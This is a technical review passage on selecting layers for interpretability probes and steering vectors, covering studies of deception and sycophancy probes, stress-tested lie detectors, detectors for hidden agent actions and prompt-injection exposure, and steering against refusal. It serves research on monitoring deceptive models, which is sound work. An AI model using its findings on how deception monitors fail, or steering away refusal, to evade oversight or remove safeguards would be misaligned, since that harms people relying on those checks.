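| Behaviour | Chosen layer | Cross-validated AUROC | New examples of the same kind | Different data | Layers chosen for steering |
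|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 and 0.654 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.737 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 0.928 | 0.802 | 6–10 |

They chose the steering layers separately, based on how much adding the direction changed the model's own judgement of a conversation. The probe and steering layers overlap only for deception, and the next section explains why they can differ.

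For deception, every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996. Layers 12 and 13 tied at 1.000, and the tie rule selects the earlier one. A researcher who only needs the probe's score can then stop the forward pass after layer 12. The rule also settles ties in advance, and little is lost if the later layers only carry the same information forward. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which probes for upcoming events in stories, also breaks ties by taking the earliest layer. It averages the validation score over several prediction distances, which is sensible when one layer has to serve several related probes.

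Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex concepts become readable in later layers. Their high-stakes examples had a median of 58 probed tokens, compared with six for deception. Three behaviours are too few to establish this, and the depth for high-stakes examples did not carry over to a larger model. McKenzie and colleagues had used the same high-stakes training data with a model of 70 billion weights and chose layer 31 of 80, which is 39% of the depth, compared with 62.5% in Bajwa and Poesio's smaller model. Model size may not explain the difference, because McKenzie and colleagues also used a different probe and selected the layer by accuracy.

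A layer sweep should use the same tokens as the final probe. One weakness of the study is that it used the layer that suited the class-mean probe for all five types of probe. The sycophantic and honest replies share a template and differ mainly in the last word, so averaging over tokens dilutes the difference. The best sycophancy probe on different data used only the last token and scored 0.879. The study chose layer 19 with a sweep that averaged over tokens, so layer 19 may not be the best layer for that probe.

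The deception probe had a perfect cross-validated score, but its results on different data show why the last step matters. It scored 0.992 on a dataset where, as in training, the answers were identical and only the system prompt differed. On role-play scenarios where the answers differed, it scored 0.654, and none of the other probe types exceeded 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio fitted these probes only at layer 12, so another layer between 11 and 20 might have transferred better.

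### Two layers that validation got wrong

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. For each probe, the researchers chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on a held-out part of that probe's training data. This gave layers between 18 and 34 for eight of the probes, but layers 4 and 5 for the other two. They replaced those two layers with layers 22 and 36, which did best on a separate dataset of deceptive role-play.

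Both problem cases came from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The instruction probe was trained on true facts that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The question probe was trained on a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", answered with "Yes" or "No".

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether the probes ranked true answers above false ones. Many of the false answers came from the model playing a persona such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In three further tests, the false answer had some other property that a probe might mistake for truth. The table gives the AUROC on each test:

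| Test | Instruction probe, layer 4 | Instruction probe, layer 22 | Question probe, layer 5 | Question probe, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers from the normal assistant, false ones from a persona | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| The same answers, all placed after the persona's prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| The false answer is the more probable one | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
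| The false answer matches a character's belief | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| The false answer follows a formatting instruction | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

Most scores at the early layers are close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The later layer's score is further from 0.5 in all ten comparisons, but in five of them it is below 0.5. The later layers gave the probes a stronger signal, but that signal often didn't track truth.

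The training data probably explain the early picks, although von Klinski and colleagues do not give a cause. The label for the instruction probe is which instruction came first. Attention heads in the first few layers can carry information about the word "dishonest" to the tokens of the fact, and the validation data contain the same instructions. The question probe can tell "Yes" from "No" at almost any layer because they are different tokens. If many layers reach the maximum score, the rule picks the earliest one, where the model has done the least processing.

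This can't be the whole explanation, because another probe was trained on nearly the same instructions and ended up at layer 34, and a third was trained on a different yes-or-no question and ended up at layer 32. The layer 34 probe used an unsupervised method, which may be less sensitive to a faint trace of the instruction.

Better training data can help more than a better layer. One of the ten probes, trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, used layer 20 and scored 0.105 on the formatting test. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe used the same layer and scored 1.000. The main difference was that their training data also included questions with system prompts that required the wrong answer, so following instructions no longer correlated with telling the truth. On the first persona test, their probe scored 0.980 and the other scored 0.899.

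An unusually early layer choice for an abstract concept is therefore a reason to check the training data for clues to the label. If the clues can't be removed, the researcher can choose the layer on a second dataset that lacks them, as von Klinski and colleagues did, but will then need a third dataset for the final test. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that their replacement layers gave the two probes an advantage over the rest.

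### Layers that differ only on new data

Two layers can score alike on familiar data and very differently on new data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct. On their scale, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. The table compares the same probe at a middle layer and the top layer, for questions with short answers:

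| Model and layer | Training data from the same dataset | Training data from several datasets for a different task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, middle | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, middle | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top | 0.54 | −0.14 |

Testing Gemma only on familiar data would reveal almost no difference between the layers. Early layers generalized worse than middle ones, but even at the middle layer, the probe was not worth using on new tasks. The probability the model assigned to its own answer, which requires no probe, scored 0.64 for Gemma and 0.57 for Llama.

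Mishra and colleagues found that many layers performed almost equally well in four models with two to eight billion weights. They tested every second layer, and a median of eight layers had confidence intervals that overlapped with the best layer's. When they chose the layer using only textbook-style questions, the AUROC dropped by 0.160 on other writing styles, such as clinical notes and casual messages. When they chose a layer for each style separately, it dropped by about 0.10. The second figure is too optimistic because they chose those layers on the test data. Still, the difference suggests that layers that perform about equally well on one style may not do so on another.

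The width of the plateau also varies between models. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) used probes to detect whether an AI agent had read malicious instructions hidden in its input, and found a wide range of good layers in some models and a narrow one in others. The paper recommends choosing the layer using a small separate set of labelled examples and then keeping it fixed, but its main results use the layer that scored highest on the test data.

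The earliest-layer rule therefore works best when layers are still tied after being compared on a second kind of data. If no such data exist, a layer well inside the plateau seems safer than one at its edge.

### Averaging and joining layers

A researcher can also use several layers instead of choosing one. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for probes that predict whether a model is stating something it believes to be false. Each design reads six layers, spaced from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, which would be layers 10, 13, 18, 21, 26 and 29 in the example model. The full dataset contains 163,016 labelled conversations.

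The simplest design trains a separate linear probe at each layer and averages their outputs:

$$\bar{s}(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} \sigma\big(s_\ell(x)\big)$$

Here $s_\ell(x)$ is the score at layer $\ell$, $\sigma$ converts it into a probability, and $L$ is the set of layers used. Hollinsworth and colleagues drop any layer whose training loss is 0.6 or more (guessing would give 0.69), but all six layers had losses below 0.6. The second design does the same with a small neural network at each layer.

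Averaging protects against one badly chosen layer, but it removes little noise when the noise is strongly correlated across layers. If the noise has the same size at all six layers and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, averaging multiplies its standard deviation by $\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/6}$. This is a 59% reduction if the noise is independent, but only 4% if the correlation is 0.9, which is plausible for layers that share a residual stream.

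Joining the layers into one long input lets a probe use combinations of them. In the example model, six layers give 24,576 numbers per token. A linear probe on this input has about six times as many weights as a probe on one layer, so it can fit random labels for about six times as many examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues' third design, EFC, limits this flexibility by compressing the joined input to 64 numbers per token. It then classifies the conversation using the averages of these numbers and how they vary together across tokens.

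### The axial probe

The fourth design, the axial probe, is a small transformer that reads the activations of the larger one. It works as follows:

1. Compress each activation to 256 numbers, and add a learned vector that identifies its layer.
2. Within each layer, use attention to combine each token with the tokens before it.
3. At each token, use attention to combine the six layers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run four times, then compute the score at the last token.

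The name refers to attending along one axis at a time. For 200 tokens and six layers, this takes about 247,000 comparisons per round, compared with 1.44 million if every activation attended to every other.

Hollinsworth and colleagues say that the axial probe has the fewest inductive biases of the four designs, since it makes no assumption about how activations represent a concept. In a model as wide as the example model, it has 7.3 million weights, about 300 times as many as the six linear probes together, so it should need more training data. It also still assumes that the concept is readable somewhere in the six layers it receives.

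On 5,000 held-out examples from Qwen3.5-397B, the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and EFC had 0.997. The single-layer neural-network probes averaged 0.956, and the single-layer linear probes averaged 0.925. These figures don't isolate the benefit of using several layers, because the two averages don't show how well the single-layer probes perform when combined. The single-layer probes also read only one token, while the axial probe and EFC read the whole final exchange. The linear probes were still improving at the highest learning rate tested, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

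To see whether more data helped, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained each design on between 3,000 and 152,980 examples and tested it on a different task, detecting hidden actions by AI agents. The table shows how much the AUROC rose between 39,000 examples and the full set:

| Design | Qwen3.5-397B | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of linear probes | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
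| Average of neural-network probes | 0.006 | 0.175 | 0.005 |
| EFC | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Axial probe | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.004 |

All 12 changes are gains, and nine are statistically distinguishable from zero. The axial probe gained more than the linear average on two models and the same on the third. The 0.175 gain may be unusual, because the 39,000-example figure for Kimi K3 comes from only one random sample. With 3,000 examples, the axial probe's results varied more between samples than those of the other designs, as expected of a flexible probe with too little data.

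With the full training set, the four designs scored within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, where the axial probe and EFC scored 0.98, the neural-network average 0.94 and the linear average 0.89. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend the axial probe or EFC, which is reasonable for someone with over 100,000 examples. But the results give little reason to expect the same advantage with a few thousand examples.

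### What ForeSight changes besides the number of layers

Wang, Wei and colleagues' *ForeSight* (2026) shows a much larger advantage. ForeSight uses the activations just after the first generated token to predict whether a model's reply will be harmful. On Llama 3.1 8B, its average F1 (a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) across five benchmarks was 73.1, compared with 59.9 for the best single layer and 60.9 for the last layer.

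Oddly, the "best" layer did worse than the last one, likely because the validation data were too small to identify the best layer reliably. Each benchmark had 408 to 792 usable replies for this model, with about a tenth reserved for validation.

Using more layers accounts for only part of the 13-point gain. At each layer, ForeSight first trains a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and keeps the dimensions with the largest weights. It groups the dimensions that behave similarly across the training examples and averages each group. It then weights each layer's averages by that layer's validation score, joins them across layers, and trains a small neural network on the result.

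The compression alone makes a large difference. In Mistral 7B, joining the full activations of all 32 layers gave 131,072 numbers and an F1 of 80.0. Selecting dimensions raised the F1 to 86.7, and grouping them raised it to 88.3 with only 640 numbers. Measuring the benefit of the extra layers would require applying the same compression and classifier to a single layer.

ForeSight also scored lower on new data. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, its average F1 on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 41.9 to 59.3, depending on the training benchmark. These scores were higher than those of the other trained methods in the comparison, but far below ForeSight's score on data similar to its training data.

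### When one layer is enough

One layer is usually enough if probes on neighbouring layers score about the same, the probe still works on a different kind of data, and the training set has no more than a few thousand examples. A probe that identifies which country a landmark is in, trained on a few thousand sentences, would normally meet these conditions. Using a single layer also gives the researcher one direction to inspect or compare with the directions for other concepts.

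Combining several layers is worth trying if the sweep shows two separate peaks, or if the best layer changes from one dataset to another. Averaging the probes is the natural first attempt, because the sweep has already trained one for every layer. Joining layers or training an axial probe makes more sense with tens of thousands of varied examples. A combined probe is worth using over the best single-layer probe only if it scores higher on a different kind of data, by more than the uncertainty in the scores.

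## Choosing a layer for steering

Someone who only wants to read a concept can choose the layer by probe accuracy. Choosing this way can give the wrong layer for steering, as it would have for two of the three behaviours Bajwa and Poesio studied.

### Why reading and steering can need different layers

A probe succeeds if the activations of two groups of examples differ in a consistent way. Steering succeeds only if the later layers turn the added vector into a different output. Let $M$ be the quantity the researcher wants to change, such as the log probability of "Seattle". By the same approximation as in attribution patching, adding a small vector $\alpha v$ to the residual stream $x^l$ changes it by

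$$\Delta M \approx \alpha\, v \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial x^{l}}$$

The gradient on the right depends on what the model computes after layer $l$. The formula does not include how well $v$ separates the two groups.

Suppose the model adds the city to the residual stream at "Needle" by layer 10, and attention heads in layer 15 copy it to the last token. The residual stream at "Needle" still contains the city, so a probe may find it there at layer 25. But if no head attends to that token after layer 15, changing the city there at layer 25 has no effect on the answer.

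Steering at an early layer can also fail because later layers may undo the change. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Stories in Space*, using the instruction-tuned version of the example model. They had the model rate how happy, sad or frightening a short story was after each sentence, and trained linear probes to predict the ratings from the activations. They then used a probe's weights as a steering vector. Steering at a single early layer changed the happiness reading there, but probes at later layers showed that the effect disappeared within a few layers. When they steered at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect lasted to the output.

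Part of this difference may come from the size of the change, since steering eight layers adds eight vectors. The choice of vector also mattered, since a single layer was enough when Bigelow and colleagues used the difference between two averages instead of probe weights. A researcher whose steering fades could therefore try a different vector before adding layers.

### How large the gap is

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* steered Qwen2.5-Omni towards joy and used a separate classifier to measure how joyful the text was. Steering at layer 27, where the probe did best, raised the probability of joy by 0.021, about the same as a random vector (0.019). Steering at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.549. This gap of about 26-fold exaggerates the effect of choosing a different layer, because it compares steering at one layer with steering at four.

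This compares four additions with one. Layer 18 alone gave 0.152, about seven times the effect at layer 27. With only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for layer 18 ran from −0.004 to 0.313. Layer 27 is also the model's last layer, so no later layer could process the added vector. The result is a good reason not to steer at the last layer, but it is weaker evidence of how much probe accuracy misleads at other layers.

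Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, compared reading and steering in diffusion language models, which refine all the words of a text together over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Two of their models, MDLM and SEDD, have the same 12-layer architecture and training data but different training objectives. The researchers steered the sentiment of the text at three neighbouring layers at a time, using SAE features. The table shows how many percentage points the share of positive texts moved between the strongest steering in each direction:

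| Model | Best layer for a probe | Steering at layers 5–7 | Steering at layers 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 8 | 74.2 | 62.1 |
| SEDD | 11 | 38.8 | 90.8 |

In MDLM, steering worked best before the layer where probe accuracy peaked. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a change at layers 5 to 7 is amplified because it passes through more of the network. That can't be the whole explanation, because SEDD has the same number of layers and steering it worked much better in the later window. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to the training objective. MDLM's probe accuracy was also only slightly higher at layer 8 (84.7%) than at layer 7 (84.0%). Choosing a layer by probe accuracy would have made steering somewhat weaker in MDLM, but would have led to the right part of the network in SEDD.

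### The full sweep

The most direct way to choose a steering layer is to steer at every layer and compare the results. Arditi and colleagues did this for refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), where they computed the steering direction as a difference between two averages.

In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) used the same approach to make models explain things by analogy. At each layer, Xu subtracted the average activation for prompts requesting a literal explanation from the average for prompts requesting an analogy. Xu chose the layer using 100 development prompts and tested it on 300 others. Another language model graded each answer from 1 to 5 on its analogy, its fluency and how well it addressed the question.

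The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which falls sharply if any one of them is low. Grades of 5, 5 and 1, for example, have an average of 3.7 but a harmonic mean of 2.1. A layer therefore gets a low score if steering there produces many analogies in otherwise useless text. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, steering raised the score from 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it at about 3.22. Simply asking for an analogy scored higher still, at 4.54.

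Xu also ran the sweep on base models, which have not had the final training to follow instructions. In Gemma 2 base models, steering had little effect at any layer. Their directions had cosine similarities of 0.37 to 0.66 with those in the instruction-tuned versions, far above what unrelated directions would give. This similarity is stronger evidence than the existence of a direction, since subtracting the averages of any two groups of prompts produces one. The base models therefore seem to contain a related direction that later layers barely use. Steering also changed their next-word probabilities much less than it did in the instruction-tuned versions, which suggests that their low scores are not only due to answering questions badly.

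The best layers tended to be near the depth where the analogy direction stopped changing from one layer to the next. This is quick to check because it only requires comparing vectors the researcher has already computed. Xu still relied on the sweep to choose the layer. Since a full sweep over layers and strengths would take about 22 hours per concept on the example model, other researchers have looked for measurements that could replace most of it.

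### Using the logit lens to predict where steering works

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposed choosing the layer with the logit lens. The main part of this method, called the Linear Accessibility Profile, is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct next word first:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{w}\,\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_w = t_i\right]$$

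Here $h_\ell^{(i)}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ for prompt $i$, $W_U$ turns it into a score for every vocabulary entry $w$, and $t_i$ is the correct next word, such as "France" for the prompt "Paris is the capital of". The bracket equals 1 when the highest-scoring entry is $t_i$ and 0 otherwise.

The profile has two other parts. One is the sensitivity of the output to small random changes at the layer. The other is a gap, $A_{\text{mlp}} - A_{\text{lin}}$, where $A_{\text{mlp}}$ is the accuracy after a small trained neural network has adjusted the activation. Billa uses the two accuracies to predict which kind of steering will work:

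| $A_{\text{mlp}}$ | $A_{\text{lin}}$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The concept is not there yet, so no method works |
| High | Low | A difference between averages fails, but nonlinear methods may work |
| High | High | A difference between averages works |

The strongest results are about which concepts can be steered at all. Billa tested 24 pairs of answers, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood, in five models with up to eight billion weights. Each concept's highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ across layers correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest increase in the target word's probability. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with a peak $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models.

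To help choose a layer, the score must predict how the effect differs across layers for the same concept. Across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and five types of task, the correlation between score and effect was 0.78. But both rise with depth, and controlling for depth reduced the correlation to 0.51. The drop is approximate because the first figure compares ranks and the second compares values. The lens therefore provides some information beyond depth, though much less than the headline figures suggest.

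Steering at the layer with the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$, excluding the last layer, gave at least 99.6% of the best possible effect on all five tasks. Excluding the last layer matters because, on geography, the lens score peaked there but steering there had almost no effect. The simpler rule of always steering at the second-to-last layer gave at least 99.6% on three tasks, 92% on arithmetic and 79% on geography.

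### Facts, refusal and the middle layer

In Billa's tests, steering failed at the middle layer but worked at a later one. Billa tried to make Gemma 2 2B answer "Paris" to questions about London. Steering at layer 13, the middle layer, did not change the text, but steering at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". OLMo 2 1B gave similar results.

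The vector in these examples may do little more than promote the word "Paris". After steering, OLMo placed both the British and the French governments in Paris, as we would expect if the vector had raised that word's score without changing what the model represented about Britain. Near the end of the network, adding a vector that points towards a word's output direction raises that word's score almost directly. Late layers are therefore a good choice for changing the next word, but not necessarily for changing a belief or a style.

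Steering against refusal worked at earlier layers, from layer 8 onwards in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. This result does not test $A_{\text{lin}}$, because Billa used a different measure for refusal, which was how accurately the direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones. That accuracy was already 98.8% at the middle layer. For refusal, this measure of reading did predict where steering worked, with a correlation of 0.945 across layers between accuracy and the effect of steering.

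On the factual tasks, probe accuracy was much less useful for choosing a steering layer. Trained linear probes scored above 93% at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, including the first. For sequences such as the months of the year, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target word's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. On arithmetic, the gap was much smaller, with an increase of 0.113 at the probe's best layer and 0.130 at the best layer for steering.

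Unequal group sizes are a more likely explanation for the high probe accuracy than the number of dimensions, which is Billa's explanation. The number of dimensions would explain high training accuracy, but these scores come from cross-validation. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, "November". If the probe's task was to separate those prompts from the rest, always answering "no" would score 98%. The probes may therefore have detected very little in the early layers, so these results are a poor example of a concept that is easy to read but impossible to steer.

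### Whether the middle layers encode answers nonlinearly

On three of the five tasks, the trained neural network recovered most answers by layer 11, while the logit lens recovered almost none until layer 19 or later. Billa concludes that the middle layers encode the answers nonlinearly. But the logit lens can also fail when the encoding is linear but uses different directions from the output.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers. At layer 10 the model stores "France" as $(1, 0)$ and "Spain" as $(-1, 0)$. The later layers rotate the activation by 90 degrees, which gives $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and the final step uses only the second number. The logit lens at layer 10 therefore gives the same value, 0, for both countries. A trained network can easily learn the rotation, so the gap between the two accuracies would be large even though every step is linear.

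The tuned lens, which applies a learned linear correction at each layer, provides a partial test. At layer 22, it raised accuracy on geography from 0.260 to 0.698, so much of the gap there came from a difference in coordinates. Overall, it made answers appear two to five layers earlier, which leaves most of the 18-layer gap for sequences unexplained. Billa takes the rest as evidence of nonlinear encoding. However, the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final predictions on ordinary web text, not to recover these answers. A fairer test would train a linear correction on the same prompts as the neural network and see whether it did as well.

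Steering may have failed in the middle layers because later layers bring in the original answer from an earlier token, which outweighs the added vector. A rotation alone would not explain the failure, because later layers would rotate the added vector with the rest of the activation, and it would end up pointing at the right word. A low $A_{\text{lin}}$ in the middle layers therefore does not prove that the concept needs a nonlinear method.

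The tuned lens was also worse than the logit lens for choosing a steering layer. Steering at the layer it selected gave 100% of the best possible effect on geography, but only 47% on sequences and 8% on analogies, and it slightly reduced the target word's probability on arithmetic. The tuned lens tends to select layers where the answer is already predictable, which may be too early for a simple vector to change the output.

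### Ranking layers by how well the examples agree

Robertson and colleagues studied behaviours that affect a whole reply, such as humour and flattery, for which the logit lens has no single correct word to look for. They ranked layers by whether different examples of the behaviour pointed in the same direction. For each concept they used five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions. Subtracting the activations for each pair on each question gave 500 difference vectors per layer, taken at the last token of the prompt. The alignment of concept $c$ at layer $\ell$ is the average cosine similarity between these vectors:

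$$\mathcal{A}_c(\ell) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} \hat v_i \cdot \hat v_j$$

Here $N$ is the number of vectors, and $\hat v_i$ is the $i$-th vector rescaled to length 1.

For example, suppose three difference vectors at layer 12 are $(1, 0)$, $(4, 3)$ and $(3, 4)$. Their pairwise cosine similarities are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.96, which average to an alignment of 0.79. At layer 20 the vectors are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$, with similarities of 0, 0.60 and 0.80 and an alignment of 0.47. The method would test layer 12 first, because a single average vector represents the examples better there.

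Robertson and colleagues gave an optimiser 50 trials to find the best combination of layer and strength. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment cut the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best result by 39.8%, from 13.7 to 8.2, averaged over three models and 20 concepts. The quality of the final result hardly changed. At their pace on Gemma 3 27B, the reduction would save about 25 minutes per concept. This saving is harder to achieve in practice, because a researcher doesn't know during the search when it has reached 95% of the best result.

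The comparison was with a search over all layers, so some of the benefit may come from skipping the two ends of the network. In Gemma 3 27B, the best layers for 19 of the 20 concepts fell between layers 28 and 42, which is also a range of 15 layers. Searching only that range would have found the best layer for those 19 concepts without calculating alignment, but the range was known only from the results. The best layers were also more spread out in Llama 3.3 70B, where the best 15-layer range covers only 15 of the 20 concepts. Alignment is more useful when the researcher has no earlier results from the same model.

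The restriction noticeably hurt steering in eight of the 60 combinations of model and concept. For references to the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma 2 2B, alignment peaked in the early layers, but steering worked best at layers 24 and 25. The restricted search lost about nine points out of 100 in this case. High alignment means the examples agree on a direction, but later layers may not use that direction.

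The researchers found that a low correlation between two alignment scores was a warning sign for such cases. They calculated the second score from activations averaged over the model's reply, as they did for the steering vector. When the correlation across layers was below 0.2, they searched the top 15 layers from each ranking, usually 20 to 25 in total. This reduced clear failures from eight to four.

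### A different layer for each input

Both methods choose one layer for all inputs. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, asked whether the best layer depends on the prompt. They used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and personality traits, with two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 14B. For each question they steered at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how much the model preferred the answer showing the behaviour:

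$$m(\alpha) = \log p(y_+) - \log p(y_-)$$

Here $y_+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_-$ is the other answer. Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to $m$ across the steering strengths. A negative slope means steering pushes the model the wrong way.

Using the best layer for each question instead of the best fixed layer raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These figures are upper bounds on what choosing a layer per input can achieve. Gadgil and colleagues picked each question's layer by testing every layer on that question, using a label marking which answer shows the behaviour, and a deployed system wouldn't have that label.

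Choosing the best layer for each question can't give a lower average slope than using one fixed layer for all of them. Suppose one layer has slopes of 2 and 1 on two questions, and another has slopes of 1 and 3. The better fixed layer averages 2, while choosing separately averages 2.5, a gain of 25%. This gain appears even if nothing in the questions could have predicted which layer would be best.

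To make the choice without labels, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the best layer from an embedding of the prompt. They tried it with an ordinary difference between averages and with a method that computes a new steering vector for each prompt:

| What varies between prompts | Steerability in Llama 2 7B | Steerability in Qwen1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.259 | 1.493 |
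| The layer | 1.502 | 1.675 |
| The vector | 2.098 | 1.888 |
| Both | 2.363 | 2.071 |

Predicting the layer improved steerability by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen, far less than the upper bounds. Adapting the vector helped more than adapting the layer in both models, and the two gains were partly additive. The predicted layers also helped when the prompts included text encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. Results on open-ended questions were positive except on truthfulness in Qwen, where the difference was within the margin of error.

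Some of this gain may have little to do with where the model represents the behaviour. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) built a similar predictor that ranked the layers for each prompt, using yes-or-no questions about personality traits. They compared it with a simpler system that guessed whether "Yes" or "No" fitted the trait, then used that guess to choose between two fixed sets of three layers. When both systems could also choose how many layers to steer, the simpler one did as well or better in 19 of 24 comparisons. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing which answer to promote. The same may be true of the multiple-choice results in *Where to Steer*, although that study did not include this comparison.

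### Steering at several layers

Steering at more layers can prevent an effect from fading, but it also increases the total size of the change. In the middle layers of the two models that Nelwan and Wicaksono studied, the vectors at different layers had average cosine similarities of 0.65 and 0.61, so steering at three of these layers is rather like steering at one layer much more strongly.

On one trait in Llama 3 8B, the model gave the matching answer a probability of 81.7% without steering. Steering at the layer with the largest average effect raised this to 89.2%, but adding the layers with the second and third largest effects lowered it to 73.6%, below the unsteered level. When the researchers instead used the correct answers to pick the three most effective layers for each question, the probability rose to 97.6%. Steering at three layers could therefore help, but choosing them by average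 effect could be harmful on particular questions.

Testing every combination of layers is rarely worthwhile. The 32 layers of Llama 3 8B form 4,960 sets of three, and Nelwan and Wicaksono tried all of them on every question. On average, the best set was at most about 2.6 percentage points better than the three layers with the largest individual effects on that question. So a researcher who has already tested each layer separately can build a reasonable combination from those results.

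Gadgil and colleagues also tried steering at the two or three layers that their network ranked highest. On multiple-choice questions, two layers worked best with the ordinary vector, while one layer was better when the vector changed with the prompt. On open-ended questions, two or three layers generally helped.

### A procedure for choosing the layer

For a model with a few dozen layers, the evidence supports the following order of work:

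1. Compute a difference between averages at every layer, using one set of prompts for the vectors, another for choosing the layer, and a third for the final test.
2. If the goal is to change the next word, shortlist the layers with the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$, leaving out the last layer, and add the second-to-last layer.
3. If the goal is to change a whole reply, shortlist the 15 layers with the highest alignment. Use both alignment scores if they disagree.
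4. Add a few evenly spaced layers from outside the shortlist, in case the ranking is wrong.
5. Steer at the shortlisted layers with several strengths. Score both the intended change and the quality of the text, and include a random vector of the same length.
6. Test the best combination of layer and strength once on the third set of prompts.

If the concept is a landmark's country and the aim is only to make the example model write "France" instead of "Italy", the second step would lead to the last few layers. Someone who wants the model to reason as if the landmark were in France should also test middle layers and ask questions whose answers depend on the country without naming it, such as which currency visitors need.

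If steering fails at every layer, a probe at several later layers can show whether the effect appears and then fades. If it does, the researcher can try a different vector, then steer at two or three neighbouring layers with a lower strength at each. Choosing a layer for each prompt makes sense only if steering works well on some prompts and has the opposite effect on others, and if there are enough labelled examples to train a predictor to choose the layer. Adapting the vector is probably better to try first.

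There is little evidence on which shortlist works better for a given concept, since Billa tested the lens on single words and Robertson and colleagues tested alignment on whole replies. The Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change at one layer affects the last, might suit both single words and whole replies, but that would need testing too. The best steering strength also depends on the layer, so testing every layer at one fixed strength can make a good layer look useless.

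## Locating a concept by causal intervention

Successful steering at a site does not show that the model normally relies on that site. To test reliance, researchers replace part of an activation with the same part from another run, then check whether the output changes as expected if that part represents the concept. This requires more assumptions than training a probe, because the researcher has to specify what role the concept plays in producing the answer, where to make the replacement, and how the concept is represented there.

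Patching a whole activation is too coarse to isolate one concept. The residual stream at the last token of "Space Needle" probably contains the landmark's city, country and opening year. Copying the entire vector from a run on the Eiffel Tower changes all of them at once, so if the model's output changes accordingly, this shows only that some information about the landmark passes through that site.

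### Swapping one part of an activation

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which part to swap. A search for a landmark's country in the example model, Llama 3.1 8B, would go as follows:

1. Choose a site, such as the residual stream at layer 15 and the last token of the landmark's name, and a subspace size, such as 128 dimensions.
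2. Take two inputs: a base, "The Space Needle is in the country of", and a source, "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of".
3. Work out what the model should answer if the base landmark had the source landmark's country. Here it is "France".
4. Run the model on both inputs and save the activations at the site, $h_b$ and $h_s$.
5. Run the base input again, but replace the part of $h_b$ that lies in the subspace with the same part of $h_s$.
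6. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent to make "France" more probable, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.
7. Repeat this for many pairs, then test the subspace on new ones.

The swap in step 5 is

$$h_b \leftarrow h_b + R^\top (R h_s - R h_b)$$

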